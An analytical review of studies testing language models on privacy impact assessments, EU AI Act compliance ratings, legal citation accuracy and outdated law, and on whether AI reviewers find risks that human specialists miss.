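Zheng and colleagues suggest that standard controls such as encryption and access restrictions recur across assessments, whereas risks often depend on how a particular system works. A model can recommend encryption for almost any system and will often be right. The baseline gives this explanation only weak support. If mitigations were much more alike across systems than risks are, another system's mitigations should have scored clearly higher than another system's risks, but the mitigations scored 0.193 and the risks 0.184. The explanation could still be right, because a real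 assessment also contains measures specific to its own system, while a model can fill its list with the most common ones.

The system descriptions given to the models may also have contained some of the answers. The step-by-step prompt included an instruction to prefer mitigations that the system already had. If a description said that only certain staff could open a file, and the agency cited the same restriction as a mitigation elsewhere, the model could match the agency's answer by copying the restriction from the description.

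A good list of mitigations is weak evidence that the review found the right risks. The judge matched mitigations separately from risks, so a model got credit for suggesting encryption even if it never named the risk that encryption was meant to address. A product team could receive a reasonable set of safeguards from a review that never mentioned appeals.

### Are models unready to automate formal assessments?

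Zheng and colleagues conclude that current models are "not yet suitable for automating formal PIAs". This seems right for the models they tested, but it goes too far as a claim about current models in general, because they didn't test any of the strongest ones. Four of the five models are small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fifth is the small version of GPT-5.4. The researchers used the full GPT-5.4 to prepare the test and GPT-5.5 to score it, but didn't test either model.

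They also argue that larger models or more reasoning alone will not be enough. Their evidence on size comes mostly from comparing two Qwen models. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised F1 on risks by 0.10 without step-by-step reasoning and by 0.03 with it. This is very weak evidence of how a much larger model would perform. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published PIA-Bench results for a stronger model.

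Studies of threat modelling, in which engineers search a system's design for possible threats, don't settle the matter. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that models running on an organisation's own computers could match cloud models at spotting privacy threats, and that several model agents in discussion could do better than one. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) attributes the differences between six tools about equally to the prompting and to the underlying model's reasoning ability. A stronger model would therefore probably improve on 0.40, but perhaps no more than a better prompt would.

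The reference assessments may omit some risks, making them less complete than the benchmark assumes. The Federal Privacy Council's *Privacy Impact Assessments* says a PIA has to demonstrate that the agency fully considered privacy from the earliest stages. But EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) says agencies treat PIAs as a box-checking exercise and often omit important information. EPIC isn't neutral, since it campaigns on privacy and has sued several agencies over missing PIAs. However, it also cites the Government Accountability Office, which found that only 6 of 24 agencies always started their PIAs early enough to influence the system.

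If a model found a risk that the agency had left out of its assessment, it counted as a false alarm. The same could happen where an agency had declared that there was no risk, as agencies did 95 times in the 73 assessments. In another field, *Beyond Words* (2024) found that models sometimes identified risks that were missing from the experts' reference. The precision of 0.44 is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

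The low recall is harder to explain by gaps in the agencies' assessments. If an agency documented a risk and the model didn't report it, the model missed it, regardless of how many other risks the agency left out. At most, some documented risks may have been included only to complete the form, and missing those would do little harm.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) avoids the problem by testing tools on two applications with known security flaws. A similar test for privacy would need systems whose privacy harms are already known.

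A model that may list only ten risks cannot find all of them in an assessment that contains 20, but this limit can't account for much of the shortfall in recall. Suppose 20 of the 73 assessments had 20 risks each and the other 53 had one each, which is roughly the worst way to distribute 451 risks. A perfect reviewer with the same limit would have a recall of 0.50 on the long assessments and 1.00 on the short ones. The average would be 0.86, about twice GPT-5.4-mini's recall. The limit matters more for mitigations, because the average assessment has more than ten.

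The researchers checked one part of GPT-5.4's work against human annotations of 151 text sections from three documents. GPT-5.4 found 96% of the passages on risks and mitigations that people had marked, and everything it marked was correct. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Simple rules based on headings and keywords found 92% of the passages, and 92% of what they marked was correct. There is no similar check of GPT-5.5's decisions about which findings match, although every score depends on those decisions.

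AI models can be unreliable judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers to a Polish legal exam and gave consistently higher marks than the human examiners, overlooking many of the weaknesses they had pointed out. GPT-5.5, the judge used here, is a newer model with a narrower task. Its instructions also make it stricter, so it may reject pairs that a person might accept. The low baseline shows that it didn't match pairs indiscriminately, but not whether it was too strict. If it was, correcting this could raise the recall more than resolving any of the other objections. A privacy specialist could test this by checking a few hundred of the judge's decisions by hand.

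PIA-Bench has no human score for comparison, because nobody gave the same descriptions to a second privacy specialist. A recall of 0.42 would be respectable if specialists working from those descriptions typically found half of the documented risks, but very poor if they found nine tenths. Mollaeefar and colleagues compared tools against several human references, drawn from the work of novices and experts on two systems with biometric login. The tools performed poorly overall and were worst at finding the threats that experts had identified. This fits the pattern in PIA-Bench, where the models found mostly the obvious risks, but it doesn't show how many of the documented risks in PIA-Bench a specialist would find.

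These results don't rule out using a model as an assistant. In a study led by Lee, who also worked on PIA-Bench, privacy experts rated assessments more highly when practitioners had written them with a model's help than with a template.

Product reviewers also face a somewhat different task. A PIA describes a system in detail, often one that already exists, and PIA-Bench sorts that description under headings such as recipients and retention. A product plan may not say who will receive the data or how long it will be kept, so a model could well miss more risks. Most of the government systems also give users little opportunity to harm one another, so a model could score perfectly on the farm loan system and still fail to notice that someone could use a running app to stalk a former partner.

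## Tests of legal judgement and legal citations

A reviewer who finds a risk in a product plan also has to work out whether the plan breaks a law. PIA-Bench doesn't test this, because a model can match an agency's list of privacy risks without knowing any law. Other researchers have tested legal judgement directly, often with the European Union's AI Act, which obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to assess them before putting them on the EU market. The best models rate a short document's compliance with a named article about as well as a legally trained person does. They are less reliable when they have to find the applicable rule, and they can cite the right article while relying on an old version of it.

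### Rating a document against one article

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, published October 2025, revised February 2026) tests whether models judge compliance with the AI Act as legal experts do. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation that the Act requires, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of it about fictional systems for uses such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt concerns one article of the Act, on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security. The researchers meant a third of the excerpts to show compliance and the rest to show a breach.

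Six people, a mix of law students, graduates and qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts, with three rating each one. A score of 1 meant a very low probability of compliance and 5 a very high one. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just below the level that Krippendorff considered enough for tentative conclusions. Two raters, one unusually harsh and one unusually generous, caused much of the disagreement. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Raters disagreed most about an excerpt on risk management in a credit scoring system, which received one 1 and two 5s.

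Ten models then did the same task with the same documents and almost the same instructions. The researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. They used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa that counts the square of each difference, so a score that is four points off counts 16 times as much as one that is one point off. These are the results for seven of the models:

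| Model | Weighted kappa | Scored above the experts | Same score | Scored below the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 16.7% | 57.5% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 30.8% | 58.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 42.5% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 20.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 20.8% | 38.3% | 40.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 54.2% | 44.2% | 1.7% |

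Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, with a score within one point of their median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. This figure can't be compared with the experts' lower rate of agreement with each other, because a median reduces the effect of an unusually harsh or generous rater and is therefore easier to match than any one person's score. The researchers ran a fairer test on 60 excerpts, checking whether the model or a given expert came closer to the remaining experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 against two, and the other seven models against none.

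The mix of documents may also have raised kappa, which tends to be higher when many cases are clear. Almost half of the human ratings were a 1 or a 5. The same models would probably score lower on a set of borderline plans, but all ten date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

### Lenient ratings and what a harsh prompt does

When o3 mini disagreed with the experts, it was nearly always more lenient. GPT-4o had the same tendency. The models were lenient even though the prompt told them to be objective and "rigorous but fair". Errors in this direction are more dangerous in a risk review, because a model that rates a breach as compliant has missed it.

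Marino and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o by asking for critical scores that were "harsh but fair". Its average bias fell from 0.46 points to 0.12, but its average error rose. That can happen because bias is the average of the signed errors, in which an overrating and an underrating cancel out, while the average error ignores the sign and adds them together. From the two published figures one can work out how much GPT-4o overrated and underrated the documents, in points per excerpt:

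| Prompt | Average bias | Average error | Overrating | Underrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous but fair | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Harsh but fair | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The harsh prompt reduced overrating by about an eighth of a point but increased underrating by about a fifth of a point, so most of the apparent improvement in bias came from new errors in the opposite direction. GPT-4o also became worse at ranking the documents, and its rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.842 to 0.791. Lowering every score by the same amount would hardly have changed the order.

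A company that cares mainly about misses might still accept more false alarms in exchange for somewhat fewer lenient ratings. But changing the cutoff for escalation may work better. With the normal prompt, GPT-4o had the second-best rank correlation of the ten models, so it could tell better documents from worse ones, and its main error was rating them too leniently. A company could have its lawyers rate a few dozen old plans, measure how lenient the model is, and then escalate anything the model scores below 5 rather than below 4. Nobody seems to have tested this on product plans.

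### Why a real plan is harder

In AIReg-Bench, each model received the text of the article it had to apply. When the researchers withheld that text from GPT-4o, its weighted kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654, and the model became more lenient. The excerpts were also short and dealt only with the requirements of that article. In a product plan, the sentence that matters is mixed in with pages on design, pricing and schedules, and has no label showing which law applies to it.

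For each breach, GPT-4.1-mini first quoted the part of the article that the system would violate, and then planned a violation to write into the document. The researchers asked for subtle violations, and the experts found most of the documents plausible. But the researchers also told the model not to produce violations that consisted of missing details. This restriction makes sense for a benchmark, because raters could otherwise disagree about whether a breach was in the system or only in the paperwork. However, missing details are a very common problem in product plans, and the restriction excludes cases like the invented running app from earlier, whose plan gives no retention period for location data.

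Models can detect missing statements when they have information about which statements should be there. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and Temu. The models checked the policies against Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data. The best run, by GPT-5.2, had an F1 of 0.94 against the researchers' reading, compared with 0.48 for an older tool built for the purpose. GPT-5.2 did this without definitions in its prompt, presumably because its training data covered the article well.

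A harder, more detailed check also covered Article 14 and separated unconditional duties from conditional ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.90 when the prompt spelled out the criteria. Without those criteria, both models did much worse, and GPT-5.2 scored below an older rule-based tool.

Then the researchers asked the models to find contradictions within a policy, such as a promise not to share data for advertising followed by a clause that allows it. For this task there is no list of things to look for. Each combination of model and prompt flagged about 31 contradictions on average, and only 9% to 26% of them were real. These figures are somewhat low because the researchers counted borderline cases as false alarms. The older tools found no real contradictions, so the models were still an improvement. But a product lawyer would have had to reject about three to ten warnings for every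 useful one.

This second kind of task includes spotting that a live map contradicts a promise on a company's help page. It also includes much of a review for lawful harms and abuse by other users, where no article of law lists what the plan must contain.

### Finding the rule that applies

A reviewer has to identify which article applies before judging a plan against it. Under the AI Act, that depends on the system's purpose and the company's role. A provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, has different duties from a deployer, which uses it.

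Many companies try to settle these questions with online compliance checkers. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them. Only two use AI, and the 48 reports analysed all came from questionnaires with fixed rules, so the results provide little evidence about language models. They do show that working out which rules apply is hard to automate with fixed questionnaires. The reports usually gave a risk level but often failed to establish the user's role. The checkers covered data governance, cybersecurity and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights less consistently than risk classification. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on such tools may create a false sense of compliance.

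*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) provides a dataset for using language models to work out a system's risk level. The most informative results so far come from a competition.

### The 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight AI assistants on 110 open questions about the AI Act. Five were specialist assistants entered by four companies and a university lab. The other three were general systems used as baselines: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a tool that retrieves passages from the Act, and an undisclosed model with built-in search. The organisers, from the German company regenold, had invited about 50 entrants, so the five that accepted were probably among the more confident.

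An expert wrote up to five criteria for each question, and an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether an answer met each one. The organisers also checked whether the assistant cited the expected articles. In a second round, the assistant answered after a long conversation. The user then replied that the answer was probably wrong and might contain hallucinations, and asked again. Only the second answer counted.

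The table shows the share of answers that met every criterion and the share of expected references that the assistant cited down to the right paragraph.

| Assistant | Fully correct | Fully correct after the complaint | References | References after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
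| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% | 82.3% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% | 61.6% |
| Undisclosed model with search | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 51.3% |

Virgolin and colleagues rank Pharos Labs first and Ansvar AI second, ahead of all the baselines, on a combination of eight measures that include brevity, tone and speed. On correct answers alone, these two were effectively level with GPT-5.5 with retrieval, because one question is worth 0.9 percentage points. They were better mainly at citing the exact paragraph and leaving out irrelevant articles, which helps a lawyer who has to check the answer but doesn't show a better understanding of the law. The other three specialist assistants did worse than a general model that anyone can connect to a copy of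 the Act.

Tone did not distinguish good assistants from bad ones. The university lab's assistant got more than a third of the questions at least partly wrong, but the judge found its tone professional and clear in 97% of answers.

The complaint harmed performance less than the organisers had expected, and two of the weaker assistants even improved. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that it prompted the assistants to try again. The pressure was also mild, because the user never said what the right answer was supposed to be. A product manager who wants to launch is more likely to argue for a particular answer, for example that the consent users gave last year covers live location sharing, and the challenge doesn't show how the assistants would respond to that.

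One question concerns a private contractor that supplies a region with gas on behalf of the public authorities there. The contractor licenses a vendor's AI system, trains it further on data from the region and starts using it under its own brand. The contractor asks which parts of the Act it should read. The expected answer includes the duties of providers in Article 16, because the contractor has put its own name on the system, and the duties of deployers in Article 26, because it also uses the system. In 39 of 48 judgements (eight assistants, two rounds and three runs of the judge), the answer failed to name both sets of duties. Pharos Labs' assistant, the overall winner, named the provider's duties but left out the deployer's. In a risk review, this otherwise correct answer would miss a whole article of obligations.

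### How far to trust the scores

PIA-Bench's scores depend on a judge whose decisions nobody checked. In Virgolin and colleagues' study, a person reviewed 50 of the judge's decisions, about half of them chosen because the judge had failed the answer or given different decisions across runs. The reviewer agreed with all 50, but in two cases the judge had contradicted its decision on another run, so agreement could have been 48 out of 50. Fifteen of the decisions were about tone, which leaves 35 about substance. The sample is small, but the result is good and suggests that a judge is much more reliable when it applies a specific criterion than when it decides whether two loosely worded risks are the same.

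The criteria are a weaker point, because the organisers told the judge never to question them. The question assistants failed most often is whether a system that only structures or deduplicates information, for a use on the Act's high-risk list, counts as high-risk. The expected answer is a clear no, and "not necessarily" fails. But a system on that list that profiles people is always high-risk, as stated in the organisers' own sample conversation. "Not necessarily" is therefore a defensible answer, and arguably a better one for a product team that hasn't said whether its system profiles anyone. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. Two questions of this kind lowered most assistants' scores by up to 1.8 points.

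The opposite error is probably more serious. An answer that meets all the criteria still counts as fully correct if it also invents a legal duty. The scores therefore measure something close to recall and contain almost no information about false alarms.

Longer tasks are closer to real legal work. In May 2026, Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, published a benchmark of more than 1,200 such tasks. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the leading models completed less than 10% of them. A task counts as complete only if the model meets every criterion, and the benchmark has 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. The low completion rate is therefore compatible with drafts that are mostly right. A model that had a 96% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would complete fewer than one task in ten.

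AI tools compare better with people on shorter research questions. *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (Ambrogi, 2025) reports that AI tools were more accurate than lawyers, although the three largest legal research platforms did not take part. According to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*, the lawyers came from a US firm, worked without generative AI, and received the same questions and instructions as the tools. A newer test, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), requires AI agents to find the relevant statutes and cases themselves with search tools, which is closer to what a reviewer of product plans needs.

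### Outdated law

The questions in the EU challenge cover the AI Act as it stood on 1 May 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It set new deadlines and added prohibitions, including one on "nudifier" systems, which generate fake nude images of people. If a team had planned such a feature for a photo app, an assistant reviewing the plan in August from the May text would have had no basis for mentioning the new prohibition, even though all its citations to the Act would have been genuine.

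The challenge itself had this problem. Testing continued until about mid-August, so an assistant whose answers already reflected the Omnibus could have lost points for being up to date.

Updating a stored copy of a law can also be difficult, because legislators often publish only instructions for changing the old text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models merged such instructions into a statute. The merged text was exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A company should therefore load the official consolidated text, if there is one, rather than have a model assemble it.

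The best measurement of how the version of a law affects a model's answer comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) contains 1,670 questions built from court decisions, and stores each cited provision both as it stood on the day of the decision and as it stands now. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. Siblings were not among the heirs at the time, but a later amendment added them. A model correctly rejected the claim when given the old text but approved it when given the current text.

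The researchers gave 13 open-weight models each version of the right provision and graded the answers from 0 to 10. Scores fell by an average of 0.25 when models had the wrong version of an amended provision. The drop was 0.45 when the amendment had changed the rule, but scores did not fall when it had changed only the wording. When the provision had since been repealed, leaving nothing in the current law to cite, scores fell by 0.79. The citation score did not reflect the difference between versions because the section number was the same in both.

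A court judges past events while a product review assesses a future launch, so the typical mistake in a review is to apply outdated law rather than law that is too new. Models learn from old text, but a plan reviewed in June for a September launch needs the law that will be in force in September. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tests for both mistakes with questions on German law. According to *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), the law at the time of the relevant events generally governs, but newer provisions sometimes apply to earlier events, for example to fill a gap. Searching for repealed laws would not be enough, because *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes cases in which a later act corrects a threshold, extends a deadline or displaces an older rule without mentioning it.

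Most published scores don't measure any of this. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades whether a model used the right version of the law.

### Law from the wrong country

A product usually launches in several countries, and models cite some countries' laws much more accurately than others. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law governs a given matter. For the GDPR, they named the right article in 94% to 100% of cases. For the Saudi data protection law, they named the right article in only 7% to 40% of cases and a wrong one in 60% to 77%. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference.

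Some questions had no correct article. One set asked which article of the Saudi law contains a deadline that appears only in separate regulations, and in six of nine answers the models invented a source for it. On questions about rights that exist in the GDPR but not in the Saudi law, the models cited plausible article numbers from the Saudi law instead of copying the GDPR's, which makes the error much harder for a foreign product team to notice.

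The models also gave confidence scores of at least 0.8 out of 1 for 91% of the citations they got wrong. This suggests that safeguards relying on a model's confidence, as some of Anthropic's source labels do, may be unreliable.

The study is small. Usage limits cut the number of answers from a planned 720 to 372, and it used free models that answered from memory, so a paid model with search would probably do much better. The practical conclusion for a product review is to give the model the text of the law, or to have someone who knows the law turn it into specific questions about the document. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (Alashwali and Alhuzali, 2026), GPT-5 read the privacy policies of online shops and answered four set questions, such as whether the policy gives a retention period. The model didn't need to know the Saudi law because the researchers had based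 the questions on it. GPT-5 agreed with human analysts more than 80% of the time on three of the four questions.

### Invented and misused citations

The best-known legal failure of language models is citing cases that don't exist. In 2024, Stanford researchers asked general-purpose models about US federal court cases, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. In 2025, a Stanford team tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. These tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free.

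These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates aren't directly comparable with Stanford's, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. They didn't count real cases cited for something the court never decided.

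If a review memo contains ten citations and each independently has a 6.57% chance of being false, there is about an even chance that at least one is false. At 1.23%, the chance is still about 12%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

Models' legal answers would still be unreliable if they stopped inventing citations. Akarajaradwong and colleagues published a leaderboard of 33 models in November 2026. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10 for its answers on Thai law, even though it could search the law in force.

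Courts are seeing more invented citations than ever. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 1,264 date from 2026. The count doesn't measure how often models make errors, because more people use AI for legal work every year and courts have learned to look for the problem. Models also invent statutes and regulations, which most product reviews cite rather than cases. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin lists a Canadian case from November 2025 in which a lawyer relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" that does not exist.

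An invented law is easy to detect, but a real law that the model has misread is harder. Alrajeh suggests that software should look up every cited article in the official text before anyone sees the answer, which would catch an act that doesn't exist or an article on a different subject. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gives an example of misreading in which the model overstates what a statute permits, which can change the analysis while the text remains plausible.

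Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can also do this checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs, such as nonexistent cases, altered quotations and wrong page numbers, and added false case summaries written by earlier models. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score was only 0.55, which implies a precision of about 0.41, so roughly three in five warnings were false alarms. A quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, and in a memo with a smaller share of wrong citations, even more of the warnings would be false.

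GPT-5 caught 83% of the misrepresented cases but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because the agent couldn't always access page numbers. Limited access should matter less for product reviews, because governments publish most statutes and regulations online for free. Checking whether a statute requires what the memo claims still takes interpretation, and the experts who rated the credit scoring system disagreed even with the article in front of them, giving it a 1 and two 5s.

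## Whether AI finds risks that human reviewers miss

An AI reviewer that misses half of the known risks in a plan could still be worth using if it finds some that the human reviewers missed. PIA-Bench can't show whether this happens, because it counts any finding that the agency didn't document as a false alarm. To find out, researchers must give people and models the same documents and have someone judge the findings that only one group reported.

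Several studies have at least partly compared the risks that AI and human reviewers find, and usually each finds some that the other misses. But the studies come from fields such as IT security, process safety and contract law, and few took the precautions needed to estimate the size of this effect reliably.

### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a company tests an AI reviewer on a plan for live location sharing. It gives the plan, the ticket and the design documents to both the AI and a trust and safety specialist. Neither sees the other's findings, because a specialist who has read the AI's list may check that list instead of thinking about what it leaves out. The specialist also needs as much time as a normal review allows, because almost any model would compare well with a rushed expert.

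Suppose the specialist reports 12 real risks and the AI reviewer reports 15, with nine on both lists. The AI reviewer found more risks than the specialist, and it added six to the human review. But if the company replaced the specialist with the AI reviewer, it would miss the three risks that only the specialist found. A weaker model could find fewer risks than the specialist and still be useful. If it found eight, five of them already on the specialist's list, it would add three.

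These counts don't measure whether the added risks would change the decision. If the company only notes all six new risks, the launch goes ahead as before, but the company might redesign the feature if one of them is that a former partner could use the map to stalk someone.

The extra findings also have to be real risks. The people who judge them shouldn't know which ones came from the AI reviewer, or they may accept a weak finding because it is fluently explained, or reject a good one because they distrust AI. Models often have a recognisable style, so someone should first remove the reviewers' names and rewrite every finding in the same form. The company could also mix in a few findings from reviews of unrelated products to check whether the judges accept almost anything.

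Finally, any second reviewer, human or AI, is likely to find something new. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 commented on scientific papers. Its points overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31% for Nature journals and 39% for ICLR, a machine learning conference, about as much as two human reviewers' points overlapped with each other. A fair test therefore needs to compare what the AI reviewer adds with what a second human specialist adds.

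Peer review also provides some evidence on decisions. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* describes a randomised experiment at ICLR in which reviewers received optional AI feedback on 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers revised what they had written. It also cites work in which reviews written with AI help gave slightly higher scores than human reviews of the same paper and raised the paper's probability of acceptance by 3.1%. So AI can shift a decision towards approval without finding anything that people missed.

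### An early comparison with security experts

In *Beyond Words*, Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues compared models with human experts at identifying IT security risks. They took excerpts from more than 50 finished risk analyses by an Italian company that works in civil and military security. One excerpt describes a login system that an in-house team built and did not test before release. The experts and the models had to identify the threats and vulnerabilities in 357 samples built from 58 such scenarios. The company's analyses served as the reference assessment.

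The researchers tested unmodified GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with and without retrieval from a database of relevant documents. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 by training it further on examples from the company's earlier analyses. Three senior reviewers scored all the answers. If an answer contained a legitimate risk that the finished analysis had missed, they could add it to the reference so that it counted as correct.

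| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Scenarios in which it added a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Unmodified models | 0.51 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Models with retrieval | 0.48 | 0.96 | 52% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0% |

The models had higher recall than the experts, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and for the unmodified models it was only 0.893 to 0.891. The experts had clearly higher precision. About half of what the unmodified models reported was wrong, even after reviewers had credited them for the risks they added.

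A model can also achieve high recall by flagging every case. GPT-3.5 with retrieval had a recall of 1.00, but its precision and its accuracy (the share of all its judgements that were correct) were both 0.468. With perfect recall, those two figures can be equal only if the model flagged every harmless case as well. The same model added risks in 67% of scenarios, more than any other model. A reviewer that always reports something will sometimes find a real risk that nobody had recorded, but people have to check all the false alarms to identify it.

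Surprisingly, the experts added nothing to the reference, although the reviewers could extend it after reading anyone's answer. However, several details suggest that this was not a good test of what experienced people can find.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of experts, but it profiles two, with three and five years of experience. The reviewers had 15, 35 and 45 years. The two experts took 148 and 211 minutes. Esposito and colleagues describe this as the time for a single analysis, but at that pace each expert would have needed roughly 1,000 hours for 357 samples. The times seem more likely to cover the whole test, in which case the experts spent about 30 seconds on each sample. They named a wrong or nonexistent threat or vulnerability in about half of the scenarios, which would be consistent with working fast.

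The form of the answers may also have mattered. The reviewers rated none of the experts' analyses as actionable, that is, clear enough for a reader to understand the threat and act on it. Like the experts, the fine-tuned model, which had learned to answer in a fixed format, scored zero on this measure and added no risks. The experts may have answered just as tersely, by picking threats from the official list, which would have left the reviewers little to recognise as new.

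The paper doesn't report any attempt to hide from the reviewers which answers came from models. It also doesn't show how serious the added risks were or whether any of them would have changed the company's decisions. Ranking reviewers by the severity of their errors can reverse a ranking based on the number of errors. In an earlier, narrower test by Esposito, described in *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), one expert made the most errors, 14, but another's were more severe. A fine-tuned model outperformed six of the seven experts in that test, while a general-purpose model did worse than the experts.

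Even models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could find real risks missing from an analysis that a company had finished and a client had accepted. The 18% and 52% figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would do this for a product plan, and the experts' 0% probably understates how well people can do it.

### Privacy threat modelling

Later work on privacy threats is closer in subject but mostly compares AI tools with each other. Bissoli and colleagues (2026) used LINDDUN GO, a card deck that helps teams discuss possible privacy threats, but replaced the team with AI agents. They compared different models and set-ups, but report no comparison with human reviewers in the abstract.

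stfbk's *PILLAR Benchmarking*, the code published for the study, scores the models on three scenarios against a stored list of answers, which the documentation describes as "generated or curated". If a model generated some of those answers, a high score would partly mean that one model agreed with another. Even if people wrote all of them, an additional threat would count as a false alarm, as in PIA-Bench.

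Mollaeefar and colleagues used human work as the reference, and the tools reproduced little of it. But they matched the threats with text-similarity software, which can't show how many of the unmatched threats were real, because a person would have to judge that.

*PriMod4AI* (2026) counts how many categories of privacy threat each tool assigns to each data flow. It warns that differences in these counts do not show that one tool is better. A tool could get a high count by assigning every category to every flow.

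The material tested in these studies still differs from a product plan. The scenarios in the Bissoli study include a data flow diagram and a database schema, which show where each piece of data goes. A product plan may not include these details.

### Hazards, contracts and research ethics

Like product reviewers, engineers who analyse hazards work from a design and imagine what could go wrong, including when every part works as intended. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they go through a process plant section by section and ask what would happen if, say, the pressure rose or the flow stopped.

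In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios written by models were semantically valid, so engineers would have had to discard about two to four scenarios for every valid one. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. The equivalent in a product review would be advising users to choose carefully who can see their location, rather than changing the feature.

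*Safety analysis in the era of large language models* reports more promising results for models that work with people. It tested ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT alone was too unreliable, but it could potentially outperform human experts when the collaboration and the prompts were carefully designed. However, neither system has users who try to get around its safeguards, as a stalker would.

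Contract review is closer to a product lawyer's daily work, but the problems in a contract are usually in the text or in an obvious gap in it. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Martin and colleagues in which tools such as GPT-4 did better than junior lawyers at contract review and issue-spotting. The 2025 paper also reports its own comparison, on a consumer's complaint against a hotel. The researchers chose one competent but not highly experienced lawyer, who received the same prompt as the models, had six hours per task and could not use AI. With only one lawyer, the comparison cannot separate a difference between people and models from that lawyer's strengths and weaknesses.

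*LawFlow* (2025) gives two examples of AI adding to human legal work on documents for setting up a business. A model flagged that a right-of-first-refusal clause lacked detail on valuation, and the legal expert agreed that this could lead to disputes. The model also flagged the lack of explicit provisions for resolving disputes, which made the expert and a student reconsider. These examples were selected, so they don't show how many bad suggestions came with them.

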